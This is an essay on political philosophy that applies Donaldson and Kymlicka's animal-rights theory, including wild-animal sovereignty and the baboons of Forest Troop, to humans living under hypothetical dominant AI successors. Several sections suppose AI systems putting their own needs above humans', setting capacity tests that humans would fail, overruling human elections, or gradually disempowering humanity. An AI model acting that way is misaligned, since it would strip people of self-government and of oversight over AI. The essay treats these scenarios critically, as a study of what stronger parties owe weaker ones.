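# Wild-Animal Sovereignty in Zoopolis and the Position of Humans under Dominant AI

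## Zoopolis and the question of reversed roles

In *Zoopolis* (2011), Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka set out a political theory of animal rights. Most earlier writers on the subject focused on animals' own capacities, such as feeling and thinking, and derived from them a list of things people must not do to animals. Donaldson and Kymlicka accept that list but think it leaves too much out. Humans have some rights simply because they are human, and others because they are citizens of one country, residents of another and foreigners everywhere else. Donaldson and Kymlicka argue that animals' rights divide in much the same way. They see wild animals as something like foreign peoples, with a right to live in their own way on their own territory, free from conquest, colonization, displacement and alien rule. They call this right sovereignty.

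The theory concerns what a strong party owes to weaker ones, and the strong party in the book is always human. AI systems might one day hold the kind of power over humans that humans now hold over wolves or whales, which raises the question of whether they would owe human communities the respect that the theory says humans owe wild animal communities. Donaldson and Kymlicka built their theory for animals, so any answer about AI is an inference from it.

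### Two layers of rights

Donaldson and Kymlicka hold that every sentient animal has basic rights. An animal is sentient if it has conscious experience, so that its life can go well or badly for the animal itself. Zoopolis, as quoted on the French review site La Vie des idées, forbids torturing, experimenting on, owning, enslaving, imprisoning or killing such an animal. Donaldson and Kymlicka consider these rights inviolable, meaning that no benefit to others is large enough to justify breaking them, so killing a baboon for its organs would be wrong even if the organs would save five people.

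Critics usually object that the capacity to feel is not enough for inviolable rights. They say a rights holder must be able to reason or to act on moral principles, and since only humans can do so, only humans have these rights and they may use other animals. Bailey (2013), in a review of *Zoopolis*, sets out the reply that the capacity for moral reasoning varies between people and within a single life. Infants lack it and the very old may lose it, so rights that rested on it would be insecure for everyone. Human rights practice has also slowly moved away from any such test. Bailey notes that the United Nations did not declare intellectually disabled people the moral equals of everyone else until 1971. Kymlicka and Donaldson (2014), in *Animals and the Frontiers of Citizenship*, conclude that inviolable rights exist to protect the weak and are not "some sort of prize" for the most rational.

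Basic rights also do not depend on how much a life is worth. A young person's death may be a greater loss than an old person's, but nobody may kill the old to get organs for the young.

Animals also have rights beyond the basic ones, which depend on their relationship to a political community. Dogs descend from wolves and, for Kymlicka and Donaldson, have the same moral status as them. But humans bred dogs to depend on them and brought them into their homes and work, so humans owe dogs things that they do not owe wolves.

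The political theorist Alasdair Cochrane doubts that membership makes this much difference. On his cosmopolitan view, what anyone owes another being depends on that being's own capacities. He argues, for example, that if a dog has a right to health care, so does a sick wild animal. Donaldson and Kymlicka (2013), in *A Defense of Animal Citizens and Sovereigns*, reply that a public health scheme works only for creatures who live by its rules. To enrol wild animals, people would have to trap them, cage them, control their food and train them out of risky habits, so a scheme that suits dogs would deprive wolves of their freedom. Donaldson and Kymlicka do accept some duties of care, such as providing refuges for wild animals that human activity has injured. Their reply is strong on the practical point but weaker as a defence of membership rights in general, because a cosmopolitan can agree that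 wolves should stay out of the scheme and explain this entirely by the wolves' own interest in freedom.

### Wild, liminal and domesticated animals

Donaldson and Kymlicka sort animals into three groups. In their recent work, they do this by whether the animals share a society with humans and whether they share a place with them. *Political Animals* describes these two axes as social and geographic.

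Donaldson and Kymlicka think humans owe domesticated animals citizenship. Their 2014 example is a pair of oxen, Bill and Lou, who ploughed the fields of Green Mountain College in Vermont for ten years. When Lou injured his leg and Bill would not work with another ox, the college decided to slaughter both and serve them as hamburgers in its cafeteria. A sanctuary offered to take them at no cost, but the college refused. Many animal rights advocates objected that the oxen had a right to life, and some said nobody should have put them to work at all. Donaldson and Kymlicka agree about the right to life but not about the work. They see Bill and Lou as members of a shared society who could have worked on fair terms, with safe conditions, medical care, a retirement and some influence over the rules. Citizenship also brings duties, so people may teach a dog not to bite.

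Liminal animals, such as the coyotes around Kingston, live among humans without joining their society. Humans do not have to raise coyote pups or find the adults fulfilling work, and coyotes mostly want humans not to harm them. Donaldson and Kymlicka therefore propose treating them as denizens, residents with secure rights to stay and be left unharmed but without full membership in the surrounding society. The city could not simply build a highway that cut the coyotes off from what they live on, but it could store its rubbish properly and scare them away from people and pets.

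Wild animals live apart from humans in both respects, as far as the state of the planet allows. Donaldson and Kymlicka mention the Spanish hogfish of the Belize barrier reef, which depends on one very particular habitat. A right to roam the world would be useless to it, but it does need humans to stop taking over or polluting places like its reef. Humans therefore owe wild animals self-government on their own territory because of how such animals manage their lives, and relations with them should resemble diplomacy between peoples. Donaldson and Kymlicka reject permanent human management even when the managers are kind.

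An animal's group depends on its relation to humans, not its species. That relation can change, and humans have often changed it by force. Pigeons were once domesticated, and many now live as liminal animals. A wolf pack that lost its forest to a suburb might become liminal too.

### From sovereignty to self-government

In December 2025 the journal *Politics and Animals* published Eva Meijer's interview with Donaldson, *Doing Politics with Animals*. In it, Donaldson calls the word "sovereignty" in the 2011 book "perhaps unhelpful". She says that she and Kymlicka meant something closer to a federation of several nations, with nested and overlapping powers, and never a single absolute authority over a piece of land. But they did not develop the idea far, she adds, and some readers took them to be defending the existing nation state, or even the settler colonial state. She and Kymlicka now speak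 of collective self-government.

*Animals and the Right to Politics* (2025), the successor to *Zoopolis*, keeps much of the earlier book's position. Donaldson says that both books defend the right of human and animal societies to govern themselves in relation to a territory. Both also defend protection from invasion, despoliation and colonization, and Donaldson says explicitly that alien rule is objectionable even when the rulers mean well.

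Donaldson and Kymlicka's account of land has changed more than their change of wording suggests. *Scale Political* (Donaldson and Kymlicka 2026) separates two sorts of political community. A wolf pack is a society, with members and norms. The wolves, waxwings, beavers and people of one region are not a society, but they need some way of governing the place they share. No group may enclose the land as its own, and each must leave room for the others to run their own affairs. Donaldson and Kymlicka draw on two treaties from the Great Lakes region. In the Dish with One Spoon, the Haudenosaunee and Anishinaabe peoples agreed to share the land as people share a meal. The Two Row Wampum, a treaty of 1613 between the Haudenosaunee and Dutch settlers, pictures a ship and a canoe travelling down one river, with neither crew trying to steer the other's vessel. On this view, a community can have a right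 to self-government without exclusive control of any territory. This makes the right easier to apply on a crowded planet, but it may also make it easier for a strong neighbour to erode.

### The reversed case

AI predominance is an assumed future, not a forecast, in which AI systems rather than humans hold most of the power to shape the world. AI successors are the systems that hold that power. In late 2026, AI systems carry out long stretches of skilled work on their own, including a growing share of AI research, but people still own and govern them. They are not legal persons, and Chesterman (2026) finds that arguments from moral worth and autonomy do not yet justify making them so. He allows that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, may one day force a deeper change in how people understand law.

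Other writers have already reversed the roles. *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (2025) uses the moral asymmetry between humans and animals as a model for judging the risks of superintelligent AI. Humans design farms, pet care and experiments around animals, and a superintelligence might arrange the lives of weaker beings in a similar way. In *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, Van Belle (2026) asks how a sentient superintelligence would judge humans, and finds very little earlier work on the question. He tentatively lists principles it might hold, and acknowledges that he has no empirical evidence for them. One, to which he gives high confidence, is that it would put its own needs above those of humans. Van Belle is guessing what AI would think, whereas Donaldson and Kymlicka's theory bears on what AI would owe. AI successors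 could owe humans a great deal without believing that they do.

The reversed case puts AI successors in the place of humans and humans in the place of wild animals. As an argument it runs:

1. What a stronger party owes a weaker one depends on certain features of the weaker party, and not on the two being equal in power.
2. Under AI predominance, humans would have those features in relation to AI successors.
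3. So AI successors would owe humans what humans owe wild animals.

The claim about power has the best support in what Donaldson and Kymlicka write. If rights exist to protect the weak, no one can lose them by becoming weak. In the Meijer interview, Donaldson draws on the political theorist Stacy Clifford Simplican to make the related point that when the right to rule rests on a capacity for abstract reasoning, those who count as capable gain the power to govern both themselves and everyone they judge to fall short. So far, humans have done the judging. In *Rethinking Human Rights for a More-Than-Human World*, Kymlicka (2024) writes that attitudes to animals may not improve until attitudes to humans change too. He points to the common charge that people exploit nature because they picture humanity as separate from it and superior. That picture would serve humans badly if AI became dominant,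 since anyone whose rights depend on being dominant loses them when something else takes that position.

One can accept all this and still think that AI successors would matter more than humans. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel considers three ways this might happen. An AI might have far more of whatever gives humans their standing, such as happiness or rationality. It might have some morally important capacity that humans cannot conceive of. Or it might split and merge so freely that nobody could say how many individuals it was. He objects to the first that people do not rank each other by happiness or rationality. Cheerful people, for example, do not count for more than even-tempered ones. Plausibly, everyone above some threshold has equal standing. The other two possibilities are harder to dismiss. But even if an AI's life were worth more than a human's,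 it would not follow that the AI could kill or own humans, just as the young could not kill or own the old if young lives were worth more. Higher standing would instead harm humans in disputes over land, energy and other things that both parties want.

The claim that humans would have the relevant features is secure for basic rights, because humans are sentient whoever holds power. It is much less secure for self-government, because that right depends on humans' relationship to AI successors, which might resemble the relationship of wolves, coyotes or dogs to humans. If Cochrane is right that membership adds little, humans would also have fewer rights beyond the basic ones, just as animals would. The argument also assumes that AI successors can have obligations.

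One of the two uses of the role reversal is to test whether humans treat animals consistently. Someone imagines aliens or AI successors who farm humans, finds it monstrous, and has to explain why farming pigs is acceptable. The test works even if AI never becomes dominant. But a Kantian can answer it consistently. A philosopher on the site AskPhilosophers, discussing smarter aliens, points out that on a Kantian view anyone who can recognize right and wrong and act accordingly is a person, and being better at it gives no higher moral status. The aliens would then wrong humans by exploiting them, while humans might still be free to use sloths as means to their ends. Challenging this position requires an argument that personhood is the wrong threshold, which the alien example doesn't provide.

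The theory's other use is as a guide to what humans could claim from AI successors. For that, the theory has to be right and the comparison has to hold in detail. Basic rights alone would leave humans poorly protected. Philosophy Now's *Why An Alien Invasion Is No Argument For Animal Rights* remarks that if superior aliens treated people the way many vegans treat animals, people would still be in serious trouble. AI successors could refrain from killing, owning or experimenting on humans and still take their land and decide how they live. A right to self-government is meant to rule that out.

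The two uses do not support each other. The consistency test extends confidence about humans to animals, whereas the guide works from animals to humans. Someone who believes in self-government for wolves only because they would want it for themselves cannot then cite the wolves as evidence that AI successors would owe it to humans.

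## What self-government protects and whether humans would qualify

Donaldson and Kymlicka's case for wild-animal self-government starts from the view, set out in their 2013 reply to critics, that every right protects an important interest against a standard threat. The right to a fair trial, for instance, protects people's interest in staying free against officials who would lock them up on a whim.

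Many groups have ways of living together that they value and that depend on a particular place. Sovereignty is the right that protects these ways of life against the four standard threats of conquest, colonization, displacement and alien rule. Donaldson and Kymlicka take these threats from human history, and their leading example is the European colonization of the Americas.

They think wild animals have the same interest and face the same threats, and they suspect that the interest is often stronger in animals, because many species can live only in very particular conditions. Flying squirrels have to nest in groups big enough to keep warm, so they need a stretch of forest that can feed a group of that size. If loggers take half the forest, the squirrels in the other half may die too.

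Donaldson and Kymlicka ask who should hold the right only at the end, and they answer that it should be whatever unit best protects the interest. For wild animals they choose the habitat with all its species, such as a reef, a watershed or a mountain range, because everything that lives there loses if outsiders destroy it. They don't think a reef has rights or moral status of its own.

### Lions, gazelles and constructed communities

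Two critics object to that last step. In *Cosmozoopolis*, Cochrane (2013) agrees that political communities are human constructions, but he thinks people construct them to pursue shared projects and to express a sense of belonging together. He finds little of either among the animals of the African savannah. Cheetahs, hyenas, gazelles, vultures and locusts have very different abilities, and cheetahs often succeed by killing gazelles. He argues that a group must have affairs of its own before it can be left to run them.

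Horta (2013), in *Zoopolis, Intervention, and the State of Nature*, argues that someone must make a political community's decisions, even if some members take no part. Horta accepts that some animal groups meet this condition, because they have leaders who decide where to migrate or whether to fight or run. Many other animals live in groups that decide nothing together. Across a whole habitat, a few species help each other, but far more often one species eats, infects or crowds out another. Horta thinks they are therefore no more a community than "warring armies" are.

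Donaldson and Kymlicka reply that their critics Cochrane and Horta reason in the wrong order when they look for communities first and then ask which of them deserve sovereignty. People often create a state precisely so that someone can exercise sovereignty, whether or not its inhabitants already feel that they belong together. Fellow citizens need not meet, agree or like each other. In some countries, several ethnic or religious groups do little more than tolerate one another, yet all of them lose if a foreign power takes the land. Savannah animals also depend on each other without needing any goodwill. Vultures and hyenas remove carcasses that would spread disease, and elephants and crocodiles clear vegetation, which lets other animals move and feed.

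This reply works well against Horta's example of the armies, since two armies fighting over a valley share an interest in stopping a third party that plans to flood it. It works less well against another of Cochrane's points. Donaldson and Kymlicka write that neither critic gives any grounds for denying that wild animals have a deep interest in keeping their way of life, but Cochrane does give some. He argues that a starving or diseased animal probably has an interest in its community changing, even if humans bring about the change. The animal may well run from them, but animals, like people, can be wrong about what is good for them. Donaldson and Kymlicka can fall back on the smaller claim that a gazelle is worse off when someone paves its savannah, even if it would be better off on a different one.

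By 2026 Donaldson and Kymlicka had made some concessions. They now separate sharing a place from sharing a society, so they can count predators and prey as one political community without claiming any fellowship between them. For example, moose and wolves travel between Algonquin Park in Ontario and the Adirondack Mountains in New York along a spur of rocky land called the Frontenac Arch. Canada plans a high-speed railway that would cut across it. A wolf pack can run its own affairs but has no way to influence the railway. A body that represented the whole region might. However, humans would have to do most of the representing, so Horta's question about who decides remains unanswered. For lions and gazelles taken together, the right looks more like protection than self-government.

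### Protection and self-direction

Donaldson and Kymlicka partly acknowledge this in a footnote. Besides an interest in keeping their habitat safe, they write, many animals have an interest in directing their own lives, which includes taking risks and making choices that no human manager has approved. They agree with Horta that social, K-selected species more plausibly have this interest. Members of K-selected species, such as elephants and chimpanzees, have few young and invest heavily in each. Many fish, by contrast, lay millions of eggs and give them no further care.

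A careful enough guardian could largely satisfy a herd's interest in protection while denying it self-direction. It could keep out bulldozers and poachers and leave the food supply intact, yet still decide where the herd went each spring. Much of the case against benevolent alien rule must therefore rest on the interest in self-direction. Where a species has little of that interest, the objection to governing it well is weak.

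### The first question of politics

The 2025 book *Animals and the Right to Politics* says much more about self-direction. In her interview with Meijer, Donaldson explains that she and Kymlicka wanted to establish that animals not only engage in politics but have a right to it. This requires that animals be competent at politics and that their politics be worth respecting. If the strongest animal just bullied the rest, humans might still leave the group alone to keep its numbers stable, but it would be hard to explain why they had a duty to do so.

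Donaldson and Kymlicka take their test from the British philosopher Bernard Williams, who held that the first question of politics is whether a group can keep order and make decisions peacefully, in ways its members accept, or only by coercion and violence. They argue that many animal groups do well on this test. Savannah elephants live in families that join into larger groups and clans, with different norms and leaders at each level. When hunters kill the experienced elders, elephant communities can break apart. Donaldson takes this as evidence that the elders held the group together by teaching and leading it, though elephants would not think of this as politics. Greater anis, birds of the cuckoo family, raise their young in groups of unrelated adults. Meijer recounts from the book that they gather in inward-facing circles during the day, perhaps to coordinate their work or to comfort each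 other after chasing off a predator.

Donaldson adds that groups meet the test to different degrees, and that a group can meet it without being equal or fair to all its members. In *Interspecies Political Scales and the Question of Legitimacy*, Cochrane (2026) still doubts that animals meet it. He writes that harm and violence are routine in animal communities, and he suspects that accepting an authority, in Williams's sense, requires a kind of intention that animals lack when they go along with a group's norms.

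The 2025 argument also fits awkwardly with the one from 2013. In the 2013 reply, Donaldson and Kymlicka treated sovereignty as a tool for protecting interests and denied that communities earn it by cooperating well. In the 2025 interview, Donaldson calls peaceful order "an important normative achievement that should be respected". A group that failed to achieve such order would then seem to lose part of its claim. The two arguments are easiest to combine if each supports a different interest. All wild animals would have a claim to habitat protection, and groups that manage their common life without constant force would also have a claim to go on managing it.

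### The baboons of Forest Troop

The most striking example of animal politics in Donaldson and Kymlicka's recent work is a troop of olive baboons in Kenya. In their account, tuberculosis killed the troop's dominant males, and the survivors, led by adult females, adopted a more tolerant culture that they passed on to newcomers. *A Pacific Culture among Wild Baboons* (Sapolsky and Share 2004) reports a similar but less tidy story.

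Forest Troop lived in the Masai Mara Reserve and slept about a kilometre from a tourist lodge. When the lodge expanded its open rubbish pit in the early 1980s, many of the troop's males began going there at dawn to compete with another troop for food. In 1983 infected meat in the pit started an outbreak of bovine tuberculosis. By 1986 it had killed every Forest Troop male who ate there, or 46% of the troop's adult males, but no other member of the troop. The males who died had been more aggressive than the surviving males but had not ranked higher on average.

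Sapolsky and Share then stopped observing the troop, apart from yearly counts, until 1993. Male baboons leave their birth troop at adolescence, and by 1993 every adult male in the troop had joined since the years of the outbreak. From 1993 to 1996 Sapolsky and Share recorded the animals' behaviour in 20-minute samples. They compared the results with their records of Forest Troop before the outbreak and of Talek Troop, about 50 kilometres away.

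Forest Troop was like the comparison troops in many respects. Its males had aggressive encounters about as often, its hierarchy was as stable, and its top male kept his place for about a year. The main difference was that Forest Troop had significantly fewer dominance encounters between males more than two ranks apart. Such encounters usually mean that a high-ranking male is harassing one who poses no threat to him, and they made up about 80% of dominance encounters in the comparison troops. Forest Troop's males also attacked females less, and males and females groomed each other more.

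Low-ranking males also showed fewer signs of stress. Before the outbreak, their resting stress hormone levels were higher than those of high-ranking males, but in the 1990s they were not. Sapolsky and Share darted males with a drug that induces anxiety, and it made low-ranking males more anxious in Talek Troop but not in Forest Troop.

How newcomers picked up the local style is less clear. Sapolsky and Share could follow only five males who joined Forest Troop and twelve who joined the comparison troops. Resident males treated newcomers much the same in all the troops. Forest Troop's females groomed newcomers sooner and sat near them more, but they did so whether or not the newcomers had just behaved well, which counts against deliberate teaching. Sapolsky and Share think the newcomers most likely copied what they saw or became calmer in friendlier company. Forest Troop had two females for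 every male, but this alone probably does not explain the pattern, since other troops with similar ratios looked like the comparison troops. *Peace Lessons from an Unlikely Source*, a commentary published with the study, cautions that a single study without an experiment can hardly settle the matter.

The study is good evidence that a troop's way of life can change and can outlast the animals who began it. It gives less support to Donaldson's claim in the interview that the surviving baboons "made a judgement and acted on it as a group", because calmer males and friendlier females could produce the same pattern without any judgement. Also, if Forest Troop did better on the first question once the harassment eased, ordinary baboon troops do worse, and Donaldson and Kymlicka describe the troop's old culture as relying on coercion. On the 2025 argument, such troops would have a weaker claim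 to run their own affairs but would keep their claim to an intact habitat.

### The capacity contract

Political philosophers often set a higher standard than Williams does. In the social contract tradition, authority is legitimate if free and equal citizens could justify it to one another. Simplican calls this a capacity contract because it treats everyone who cannot debate the nature of society in abstract terms as a ward. Donaldson objects that the wards include many humans as well as all other animals, and that their guardians have appointed themselves. She and Kymlicka instead base legitimacy on trust, belonging and willing participation. Members need not be able to state their group's rules, as long as they treat the rules as their own and do not obey only out of fear.

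According to Donaldson and Kymlicka, most of their colleagues think that animals get political justice if human decision-makers give proper weight to their interests. On this view, which is a form of guardianship, politics on behalf of animals is enough, and politics by animals is unnecessary or makes no sense.

Antoine Grandjean, who reviewed *Zoopolis* for La Vie des idées in 2014, thinks the dispute pays too much attention to intelligence, when what animals lack is responsibility. Nobody can hold a cat responsible for killing a blackbird, and he argues that citizenship and international justice make sense only among beings who can answer for their conduct, or could come to do so.

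### Humans in the place of wild animals

In the reversed case, humans meet nearly all of these conditions, including the ones that critics use to exclude animals. Their ways of life depend on particular places, and AI successors could displace or rule them. Humans are social, have few young and care for them for years, so they belong to the group for which Horta agrees with Donaldson and Kymlicka that self-direction matters most. They have the shared projects that Cochrane looks for and the decision-makers that Horta requires. They can knowingly accept an authority and answer for what they do. Someone could therefore reject everything Donaldson and Kymlicka say about animals and still believe that humans are entitled to govern themselves.

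The comparison sometimes favours wild animals. A hogfish cannot live away from its reef, but people can live almost anywhere, so people often have a weaker protective interest in any one place. If AI successors offered to move a town and rebuild it better elsewhere, the townspeople's objection would rest mostly on their attachment to the place and their wish to decide for themselves.

It is also unclear which humans would hold the right. It could go to existing states, to smaller peoples or, if AI successors threatened everyone alike, to humanity as a whole. Humanity has little of the fellow feeling that Cochrane expects of a political community, but on Donaldson and Kymlicka's account that would not matter, since people can construct a community to serve the purpose. It would matter a great deal, however, if AI successors did the constructing. Humans could object to the boundaries drawn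 around them, as hogfish cannot when humans draw boundaries around a reef. Colonial powers have often drawn borders for the peoples they ruled, and if AI successors decided which human communities existed, that decision could itself be a form of alien rule.

Donaldson and Kymlicka raise two further doubts about humans in particular. They mention the political theorist Margaret Moore's view that a right to self-government depends on living sustainably, and suggest that animal politics is often more legitimate than human politics by that standard. They also write that human societies govern themselves by destroying animals' ability to do the same, which undermines "any moral foundation" for human claims. AI successors that wanted to refuse humans self-government could cite both passages. But Donaldson and Kymlicka want humans to share power with animals, and do not suggest that a third party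 should take power from humans.

### A bar that humans would fail

Since humans pass the usual tests, AI successors that wanted to exclude them would need a new one. They could model it on the capacity contract, in which humans have held that those who rule must be able to justify society's rules in abstract terms. The new test might require rulers to be able to foresee the effects of a policy over a century, or to inspect one another's reasoning directly. Humans would fail and become wards. AI successors could defend the test by appealing to superior rationality, which Schwitzgebel considers as a ground for higher standing.

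A contract theorist can give the Kantian's reply about smarter aliens, that anyone who reasons well enough has full authority and reasoning faster or better adds none. This is a good reply for most adults, but it leaves out infants and people with severe intellectual disabilities, whom the theory already makes wards of those it counts as capable. Once AI successors also count as capable and hold most of the power, the theory doesn't guarantee that the guardians will be human.

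Donaldson and Kymlicka can reject the new test on two grounds. On their 2013 argument, a community has an interest in not being conquered whether or not it could out-argue the conqueror. The conqueror's intelligence does not reduce that interest and may well increase the threat. On their 2025 argument, legitimacy depends on whether a group's own members accept how it runs itself, not on whether an outsider could govern it better. Donaldson's complaint about self-appointed guardians also applies directly to an AI that sets and grades the test and then rules those who fail.

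The animal case helps humans most on the question of ability. If baboons have a right to run their own troop even though their abilities are far below ours, then a wide gap in ability does not cancel that right, and humans do not need AI successors to set the threshold for it below human abilities. *Human rights without human supremacism* (Kymlicka, 2020) describes a similar choice in the history of human rights. Early defenders of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights argued that people have rights because they are superior to animals. Later defenders appealed to what people share with animals, namely a point of view of their own and a body that others can hurt. In the 2010s some writers returned to the argument from superiority, now framed as dignity. Only the argument from shared features would certainly still support human rights if something superior to humans arrived.

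### What the stronger party must already accept

The derivation assumes that human interests count. It starts from interests important enough to deserve protection and works out what would protect them, so it would not persuade AI successors that give those interests no weight. Donaldson and Kymlicka wrote for humans, most of whom believe that infants have inviolable rights. Much of their case for animals' basic rights consists in arguing that this belief commits readers to the same rights for animals, but AI successors may not share the belief.

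The demand for consistency might still apply to AI successors if they differed greatly in ability and protected the weaker systems among them. Humans could then ask why weakness should count against humans alone. This argument would not be available if the successors readily discarded weaker systems.

Risse (2023), in *Moral Status and Political Membership*, considers what moral status a superintelligence might acknowledge in humans. In his first scenario, AI enters human life slowly and relatively harmoniously, and humans have to decide what status to give machines. For this scenario, Risse asks whether taking part in politics requires some mental capacity beyond intelligence and self-consciousness, and he finds it useful to consider what people should say about animals. In his second scenario, the change is radical and AI rapidly surpasses human ability. The pressing question is then how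 the superintelligence views humans, and Risse thinks philosophy is badly unprepared for it.

Risse also discusses the political scenarios that the physicist Max Tegmark has proposed for life after such a change, and adds one in which humans and superintelligences share a political order based on public reason. Public reason is generally understood as the idea that people who disagree deeply should justify their common rules by reasons that all of them can accept. Humans who can exchange reasons with a superintelligence would be much better off in this order than as wards. But if taking part required this ability, Donaldson's criticism of the capacity contract would apply again. Humans would also share this order with AI successors, whereas self-government would give them one of their own.

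AI successors might accept that humans matter without needing to be persuaded. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, discusses the view that a superintelligence would necessarily have morally adequate goals, perhaps because intelligence and the ability to reason about morality depend on each other. Even if that view were true, humans would win basic rights more easily than self-government. In Our Hen House's *Animals and the Right to Politics with Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka* (2026), an interview about the book, Donaldson and Kymlicka place the "inner citadel of human supremacism" in the refusal to see animals as political beings, a refusal that can persist among people who accept that animals have moral status. AI successors could likewise spare human lives and weigh human interests with care, yet regard human elections as a kind of herd behaviour that they were free to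 overrule.

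## Whether humans would be wild, liminal or domesticated

What AI successors owed humans would depend partly on how humans lived with them, just as what humans owe wolves and dogs depends partly on how those animals live with people. Humans' ability to run their own affairs would therefore not be enough to entitle them to self-government.

### Shared places and shared societies

Donaldson and Kymlicka ask whether a group of animals shares a place with humans and whether it shares a society with them. The group shares a place if its habitat overlaps with that of humans, and a society if both take part in one scheme of cooperation, with common work, norms and services. Donaldson and Kymlicka complain that theories of citizenship usually confuse the two, as if everyone who lived in a place also belonged to one society.

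Animals count as wild when they have very little contact with humans in their daily lives and do not see themselves as part of a community with humans. Human activity still affects them, since global warming changes the boreal forest and the ocean, and states claim much of the land where they live.

Liminal animals live among humans without being part of human society. House mice and brown rats live only around human buildings. Raccoons and crows moved into cities for food and shelter, and other animals came because their habitats were disappearing. Many have become nocturnal so that they can use the city while avoiding people.

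Domesticated animals share both a place and a society with humans. Hardly any animal fits the fourth combination, a shared society without a shared place, but AI easily could. Systems running in orbit or in a distant data centre could teach children, set prices and diagnose the sick in a town where they were not physically present. Donaldson and Kymlicka designed their scheme for creatures with bodies, and AI successors might not have a location in the sense that a coyote does.

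### The marks of domestication

Donaldson and Kymlicka classify a kind of animal as domesticated if humans have confined it, bred it over generations to serve human purposes, and made it dependent on human care. Most domesticated animals can no longer leave, because humans have settled much of the land they could use, wild animals need the rest, and the herds have lost the traditions that once let them survive without humans.

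Kymlicka and Donaldson compare domesticated animals to slaves and indentured labourers, whom a society brings in as a caste to serve it. Justice for freed slaves meant making them full members of the society they already lived in, not sending them or their descendants to Africa. Kymlicka and Donaldson apply the same reasoning to Heck cattle in the Netherlands, and describe the cattle's forced return to the wild as a kind of eviction. Domesticated animals may look for ways to leave human society, but humans may not force them out.

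Domestication also makes citizenship practical. Humans could hardly share a political community with spitting cobras or blue whales, but centuries of close contact have made dogs and cattle good at trusting humans and working with them. Citizenship would give these animals a right to protection from disasters. When New Orleans evacuated during Hurricane Katrina, the authorities told people to leave their pets behind, and many refused to go. A later federal law requires emergency services to prepare to rescue pets, but it does not cover farm or laboratory animals.

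Dependence alone does not make an animal domesticated. House mice depend completely on human buildings, but Donaldson and Kymlicka class them as liminal because humans did not breed them to need those buildings and do not cooperate with them. This is a problem for humans under dominant AI, because depending on AI would not by itself make them domesticated.

### Three futures for humans

Nobody knows how humans and AI successors would live, but most possibilities fall into three broad types. Under separation, AI successors move most of their activity off Earth, or to places where few people live, and human societies keep their own economies. Under cohabitation, humans and AI successors share cities and markets, but AI successors have their own society, to which humans do not belong. Under dependence, AI successors grow the food, build the houses and run the hospitals, and humans could not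 manage without them.

| Future | Shared place? | Shared society? | Closest animal group | What humans could claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | No | No | Wild | Self-government on their own territory |
| Cohabitation | Yes | Little or none | Liminal | Denizenship: secure residence and protection from harm |
| Dependence | Yes | Yes | Domesticated | Co-citizenship: a share of what the society produces and a say in its rules |

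In an electricity shortage, AI successors would have different duties to humans under each arrangement. Under separation, they would have to leave the humans' power stations alone, but they would have no general duty to supply humans with electricity. Under cohabitation, they could not build something that cut a human district off from the grid, just as Kingston could not build a highway that cut off its coyotes, but they would not have to supply the district themselves. Under dependence, humans would be members of the society that was short of power, so they would have a claim to a fair share of the electricity and to some influence over the rationing.

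Co-citizenship therefore gives humans the strongest claim to be looked after, but it would make them less independent and give them duties. AI successors could teach humans manners, as people teach a dog not to bite, provided that the rules let all members of the society flourish. They could also expect humans to contribute in ways that suit their interests and inclinations, much as Kymlicka and Donaldson would allow people to graze sheep around solar panels.

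Cohabitation is the hardest of the three to classify. Donaldson and Kymlicka treat coyotes as liminal partly because they share no economic life with humans. Humans who sold their work to AI successors every day would look more like members of the same society, even if the AI successors preferred to call them neighbours.

### Why separation fits poorly

Wild animals did not make humans and do not rely on them, whereas humans make AI systems and train them on human writing, and more than a billion people now use them. *Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026) points out that an AI trained on the vast written record of human life would probably understand the human point of view far better than humans understood its own. People who study wolves have no comparable record to learn from.

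On Donaldson and Kymlicka's scheme, a group's status depends on its present relations, so humans would become something like wild animals if their AI successors really left, even though humans had built them. But work on gradual disempowerment describes AI becoming more involved in human society.

Gradual disempowerment is the idea that humans could lose control of their institutions without any AI seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they need people. Firms need workers, and workers' wages buy what firms sell. In the United States, payments for labour have made up about 60% of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. States need taxpayers, soldiers and citizens who mostly obey the law without force, and this need has pushed them to provide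 schools and extend the vote.

Suppose AI then does most of this work better and more cheaply. People could lose control even if no AI wants power. Firms that keep people in charge lose business to firms that don't. People see less point in learning skills that AI will soon have, so fewer of them could take the work back. A government that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to voters. Voters might try to use the state to protect their jobs, but companies that profit from AI would also use their growing wealth to influence it.

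Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more severe outcome, which roughly match cohabitation and dependence. In the milder one, humans stay rich, but a shrinking share of the world's activity has anything to do with them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which are by some measures livelier than ever but marginal within modern states. In the severe one, humans struggle to meet basic needs and have no influence on the economy around them. The comparison here is with cattle on an industrial farm, "fed and housed by systems they neither comprehend nor influence".

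### Whether humans would stay dependent

There is already some evidence that relying on AI weakens human skill. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) cites a finding that endoscopists, doctors who look for growths in the bowel with a camera, had a 21% lower detection rate when AI help was taken away after 12 weeks. The paper also offers a mathematical model in which people learn only by practising and forget what they do not practise. People in the model keep their skills if AI capability is below a certain level, but above it they collapse into dependence and do not recover. Occasional AI failures help, because they force people to practise. The endoscopy finding comes from real doctors, but the threshold comes from the model's assumptions, and a drop in one medical skill is far less than a society losing the ability to feed itself.

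Dependence also need not mean a loss of control. People rely on electricians and pilots without being ruled by them, and they often delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the rules or choose someone else. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilization and have no realistic way to get it back. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people use AI chatbots, makes the related point about individuals that deferring to an AI is not harmful in itself, but can become so if it distorts their picture of reality or leads them to judgements that are not really their own.

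The main objection to this account is that people would fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the problem worse and leave out protest, regulation and changes in public mood, which have redirected earlier technologies. He expects serious social conflict over AI, possibly set off by the mere expectation of very powerful systems. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they think AI would also weaken the institutions people would use to resist. They and Jedlička therefore disagree about how strong the resistance would be. History can only partly settle this, because no earlier technology could replace people in nearly every kind of work.

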